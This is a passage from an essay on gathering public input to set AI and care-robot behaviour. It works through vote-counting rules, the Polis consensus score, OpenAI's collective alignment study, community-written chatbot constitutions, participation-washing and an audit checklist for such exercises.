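In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) separate the limits set by law and safety rules, which aren't open to a vote, from the ethical choices that remain within them. Because preferences vary and change, they want developers to specify how a system learns people's preferences and updates what it has learned, instead of fixing its behaviour in advance.

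A modest version for the robot would be a fourth rule that lets the user withdraw her agreement at any time and has the robot ask for it again once a year. A robot that negotiated between Mrs Hill and her daughter by itself would be much harder to test, and the paper offers a research agenda for such robots rather than a working system.

### How the counting rule can decide the winner

The three rules don't cover whether the robot should tell anyone about a refusal. Suppose 15 people rank three behaviours: A, obey and stay silent; B, obey for now but remind once later; and C, tell a carer.

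- Six people rank them A, B, C.
- Five rank them C, B, A.
- Four rank them B, C, A.

One way to count is to give 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third:

*A: 6 × 2 = 12*

*B: 6 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 19*

*C: 5 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 14*

Other common rules produce different winners from the same rankings:

| Rule | A: obey | B: remind once later | C: tell a carer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
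| Most first choices | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |
| Ranking points | 12 | 19 | 14 | B |
| Rivals beaten head to head | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Drop the option with fewest first choices, then recount | 6 | Out | 9 | C |

B beats A by 9 to 6 and C by 10 to 5. But under the last rule, B drops out first and its four supporters move to C, which wins. An organiser could therefore report any of the three as the people's choice with accurate figures.

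A does well on first choices only because its opponents split between B and C. Nine of the 15 people rank A last, and it would lose to either B or C in a choice between just the two. A also leads C by only one person, and that lead would mean even less if the 15 had answered after talking in teams.

For a default that will apply in thousands of homes, counting ranking points or head-to-head comparisons seems better than counting first choices, because most people shouldn't have to live with the option they like least. But a ranking doesn't show how strongly people object. Somebody who ranks C last might just find it unnecessary, or might refuse to have the robot in the house. So the organiser should also ask about each behaviour, "Could you live with this?" They should choose the counting rule before seeing any answers and publish the full rankings so that others can try a different rule.

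### Rewarding agreement across groups

A majority can outvote the same minority on every question. Polis, an online platform where people vote on statements, has a score designed to prevent this by ranking statements higher when they have agreement across opinion groups. Huang and colleagues also favored such agreement when they chose statements for their public constitution.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains the calculation. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a random member agrees with the statement, then multiplies the estimates together:

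*Score = (agrees in group 1 + 1) ÷ (votes in group 1 + 2) × (agrees in group 2 + 1) ÷ (votes in group 2 + 2) × …*

Adding 1 and 2 gives a group that hasn't voted an estimate of one half, and it keeps the software from dividing by zero.

Suppose 100 people form one group of 80 and another of 20, and everybody votes on two statements about the robot:

| Statement | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Total | Score |
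|---|---|---|---|---|
| It should tell a relative about every missed dose | 76 agree | 4 agree | 80 | 77/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.21 |
| It should tell a relative only if the user has agreed to this | 52 agree | 13 agree | 65 | 53/82 × 14/22 ≈ 0.41 |

The first statement has 15 more supporters but scores about half as high, because most of the smaller group rejects it. If the 20 are mainly people who would have the robot in their homes, this seems a better result than a simple majority would give.

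The result depends on how the software draws the groups, as The Computational Democracy Project points out. Suppose it had split the same 100 people into two groups of 50, with 40 supporters of the first statement in each. The second statement has 33 supporters in one group and 32 in the other. The first statement now wins:

*First: 41/52 × 41/52 ≈ 0.62*

*Second: 34/52 × 33/52 ≈ 0.41*

Scores from conversations with different numbers of groups aren't comparable either. A statement with 70% support in every group scores about 0.49 with two large groups and about 0.24 with four.

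Opinion groups are also based on voting patterns, not people's circumstances. Four care users among 100 participants may be scattered across the groups, in which case the score doesn't protect them. An organiser who wants to protect them has to count their votes separately. Because the score rewards agreement, it also works better for choosing between specific conditions than between vague principles.

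### When to report disagreement

If reasonable counting rules produce different winners, the organiser should report that disagreement before naming any winner. The same applies if the result changes between the balanced wording and a loaded one, or if the people most affected disagree with everyone else. The organiser should also treat a narrow result with caution, because answers to close choices are unstable.

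For the 15 people above, an honest report might read:

> No behaviour was the first choice of a majority. Nine people preferred a later reminder to silence, and ten preferred it to telling a carer. Nobody ranked the reminder last. Six people ranked telling a carer last, and we don't yet know whether they would accept it under any condition.

Based on this, the developers might build the later reminder, leave out the message to the carer for now, and ask the six about conditions.

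They could also add a setting that lets each user choose. This works for the number of reminders, which mainly affects the user. It works less well for messages to a carer, because the carer will have to respond to them. Many people never change a setting, so somebody still has to choose the default. Sometimes the company shouldn't release a function until it knows more.

### What OpenAI did with public input

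This work matters only if it changes the system. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) is a useful case because the company published its method and many of the method's weaknesses. It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot and, for each request, ranked four possible responses, explained the ranking and wrote criteria for a good answer.

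OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it refers to pairs of responses, chance alone would produce 50%. The model also relied on its own reading of a document that leaves much unspecified, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading.

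The researchers tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In the first, an AI model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and an AI model checked them against participants' written reasons. The second method was slower but found things the first missed.

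The proposals then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the project, gives some of the decisions:

| Subject | August 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive political content for a broad audience | Adopted: the new wording allows it whatever the topic, party or politician | OpenAI said adopted changes would appear in the next Model Spec |
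| Political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale | The October 2025 Model Spec rules out targeted manipulation |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until further research and safeguards | Announced in October 2025, postponed in March 2026 |
| Indirect hints of suicide | A researcher inferred that participants wanted the model to notice them | The October 2025 Model Spec treats strong hints as a risk |
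| Criticism of pseudoscience | Participants' rankings differed from the model's | The October 2025 Model Spec has an example that allows criticism of "conversion therapy" |

The adopted change in the first row only clarifies a rule that already allowed most such content. The two proposals OpenAI didn't adopt would have let its models do something new. In the last two rows, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is consistent with what participants wanted, but the timing alone doesn't show that the survey led to the wording, since experts or other users may have asked for the same things.

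Erotica is the clearest example of a decision that changed later, though the survey probably had little to do with the change. Many users and developers had been asking for a "grown-up mode" since the first Model Spec in May 2024. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive announced that verified adults would soon be able to generate erotica (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). The Model Spec published later that month still prohibited it by default and described the change as something OpenAI was exploring.

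Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers* reports that the company's council of advisers on well-being objected unanimously in January 2026, warning about emotional dependence and access by minors. In March, OpenAI postponed the launch but said it still planned to release the feature. Its system for estimating users' ages had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week.

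The survey participants were not asked to weigh these risks. OpenAI lists this among the study's limitations, using the example of erotica, where people judged responses without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. Participants and advisers were answering different questions, though their conclusions seem opposite. Participants would have given a more useful answer if the scenario had included the age system's error rate.

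OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals either, so it can't be sure that it understood the participants correctly. But it published their answers as a dataset, which lets outsiders give the same requests to newer models and check whether the responses are closer to what participants preferred.

That test is necessary because changing the document doesn't immediately change the product. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, still lists collective alignment as a feedback mechanism the company is investing in. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values and, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), invited comments on the values and the trade-offs between them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company said its current models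 don't yet fully reflect the new version.

### Communities that wrote their own rules

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which worked on Collective Constitutional AI, has tried giving people more control. CIP's *Community Models* describes three groups that each wrote a constitution and received a chatbot that follows it. Members proposed principles and voted on them through Polis, and each constitution included only the principles with high support in every opinion group. Each chatbot drafts a response, checks it against the constitution and revises it before the user sees it.

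Sri Lankan journalists wanted a chatbot that could explain AI policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English. Nigerian influencers wanted one that would warn them about ethical problems and suggest local solutions first. The third group, the Second Life Project, supports people returning to society after long prison sentences. Its constitution puts legal advice ahead of contact with a parole officer, because standard advice can get former prisoners into trouble. For example, therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what they hear.

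This rule is specific and has a reason behind it, and an outside expert probably would not have thought of it. It also resembles Mrs Hill's case, since both involve a helper who may report to someone else.

All three groups finished their constitutions and got their chatbots, but members often didn't use the chatbots much. CIP thinks this is partly because anyone can already steer an ordinary chatbot by telling it what they want. It now recommends community rules for systems that individuals can't adjust, such as a hospital's triage software or a school district's AI tutor. It also suggests starting with specific failures of existing systems instead of abstract values.

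These lessons are plausible, but they come from the organisation that ran the project, which gives no usage figures and had no comparison group. The three communities decided the rules for chatbots they then had little reason to open, whereas OpenAI's participants only advised on a product that hundreds of millions of people use. An organiser needs to check both who made the decision and whether anyone uses the result.

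A care robot is somewhere between a personal chatbot and a hospital system. Mrs Hill can change its settings if she owns it, but perhaps not if a care company installs the same robot in 500 homes, where the case for collective rules is stronger.

### Consultation without power

Suppose the robot's manufacturer holds a good workshop with patients, ignores the results and prints "designed with patients" on the box. The patients would be worse off than if the manufacturer had never consulted them, because the label would make people less likely to listen to the robot's critics.

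Sloane, Moss and colleagues called this kind of thing "participation-washing" in their 2020 paper *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and warn that involving a community can amount to exploiting it. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues are more hopeful about participation, but they also warn that organisations can co-opt it, and they want people to ask who mainly benefits.

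The criticism applies to nearly every project in which a company pays for the sessions, chooses the questions and makes the final decision. Good facilitation doesn't resolve it, because even an excellent discussion can have no effect on that decision.

Organisers can reply by committing themselves in public before the first session. For the medication robot, the manufacturer might publish this:

> By 1 June, we will decide whether the robot gives a further reminder after a refusal. If at least 15 of the 20 participants privately accept a constraint, including at least three of the four who receive care at home, we will build it or publish our reason for not doing so within 60 days. The only reasons we will accept are that the constraint is unlawful, that a named clinician considers it unsafe, or that our engineers have tried it and published why it failed.

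The constraint in the sample record would have failed this test. Fifteen people supported it, but only one of them receives care at home, so the manufacturer would have had to revise it and ask again.

Such a commitment makes it hard for the manufacturer to claim public support for a decision the public rejected, or to invent a convenient objection afterwards. It gives participants little power, because the manufacturer still writes the terms and may break its promise. A care company that buys the robots could put the commitment into the purchase contract, which would let the company enforce it.

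In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes something similar for the US government. A council of 100 randomly selected citizens would study AI for three months and then choose three constitutions. AI companies could decline to use any of the three, but they would give up federal contracts that require one.

The council would have real power to select constitutions, but others would write them, and experts from government and industry would compile its training materials. Nobody has tried this yet. The approach also suits large AI companies with government customers better than a small manufacturer of care robots, for which a purchase contract or a regulator's approval would be a more realistic way to impose requirements.

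### An audit checklist

These questions are for anyone judging a finished exercise, including their own. A "no" to any of the last five is the most serious, because it means participants may have had no effect on the system.

1. Did the organiser announce beforehand which decision was open, who would make it and on what grounds that person could overrule the participants?
2. Did enough of the people whom the system affects most take part, and does the report give their answers separately?
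3. Did the scenarios force a choice between principles, with a benefit and a drawback for each action?
4. Could participants reject all the options or name a condition?
5. Did people answer privately before and after any discussion, and did the analysis allow for teammates influencing one another?
6. Does the record include reasons in participants' own words, and the number and roles of those who disagreed?
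7. Did the organiser choose the counting rule before seeing the answers, and does another reasonable rule give the same result?
8. Can a reader trace each requirement back to a scenario and a reason, and see which details the developers added?
9. Did participants see the final requirements and confirm that these matched what they meant?
10. Is there a published decision for every proposal, with a reason, a date and the name of whoever decided?
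11. Did somebody test the finished system on the participants' own scenarios, and again after each major update?
12. Can users or their representatives get a requirement changed if it works badly in practice?
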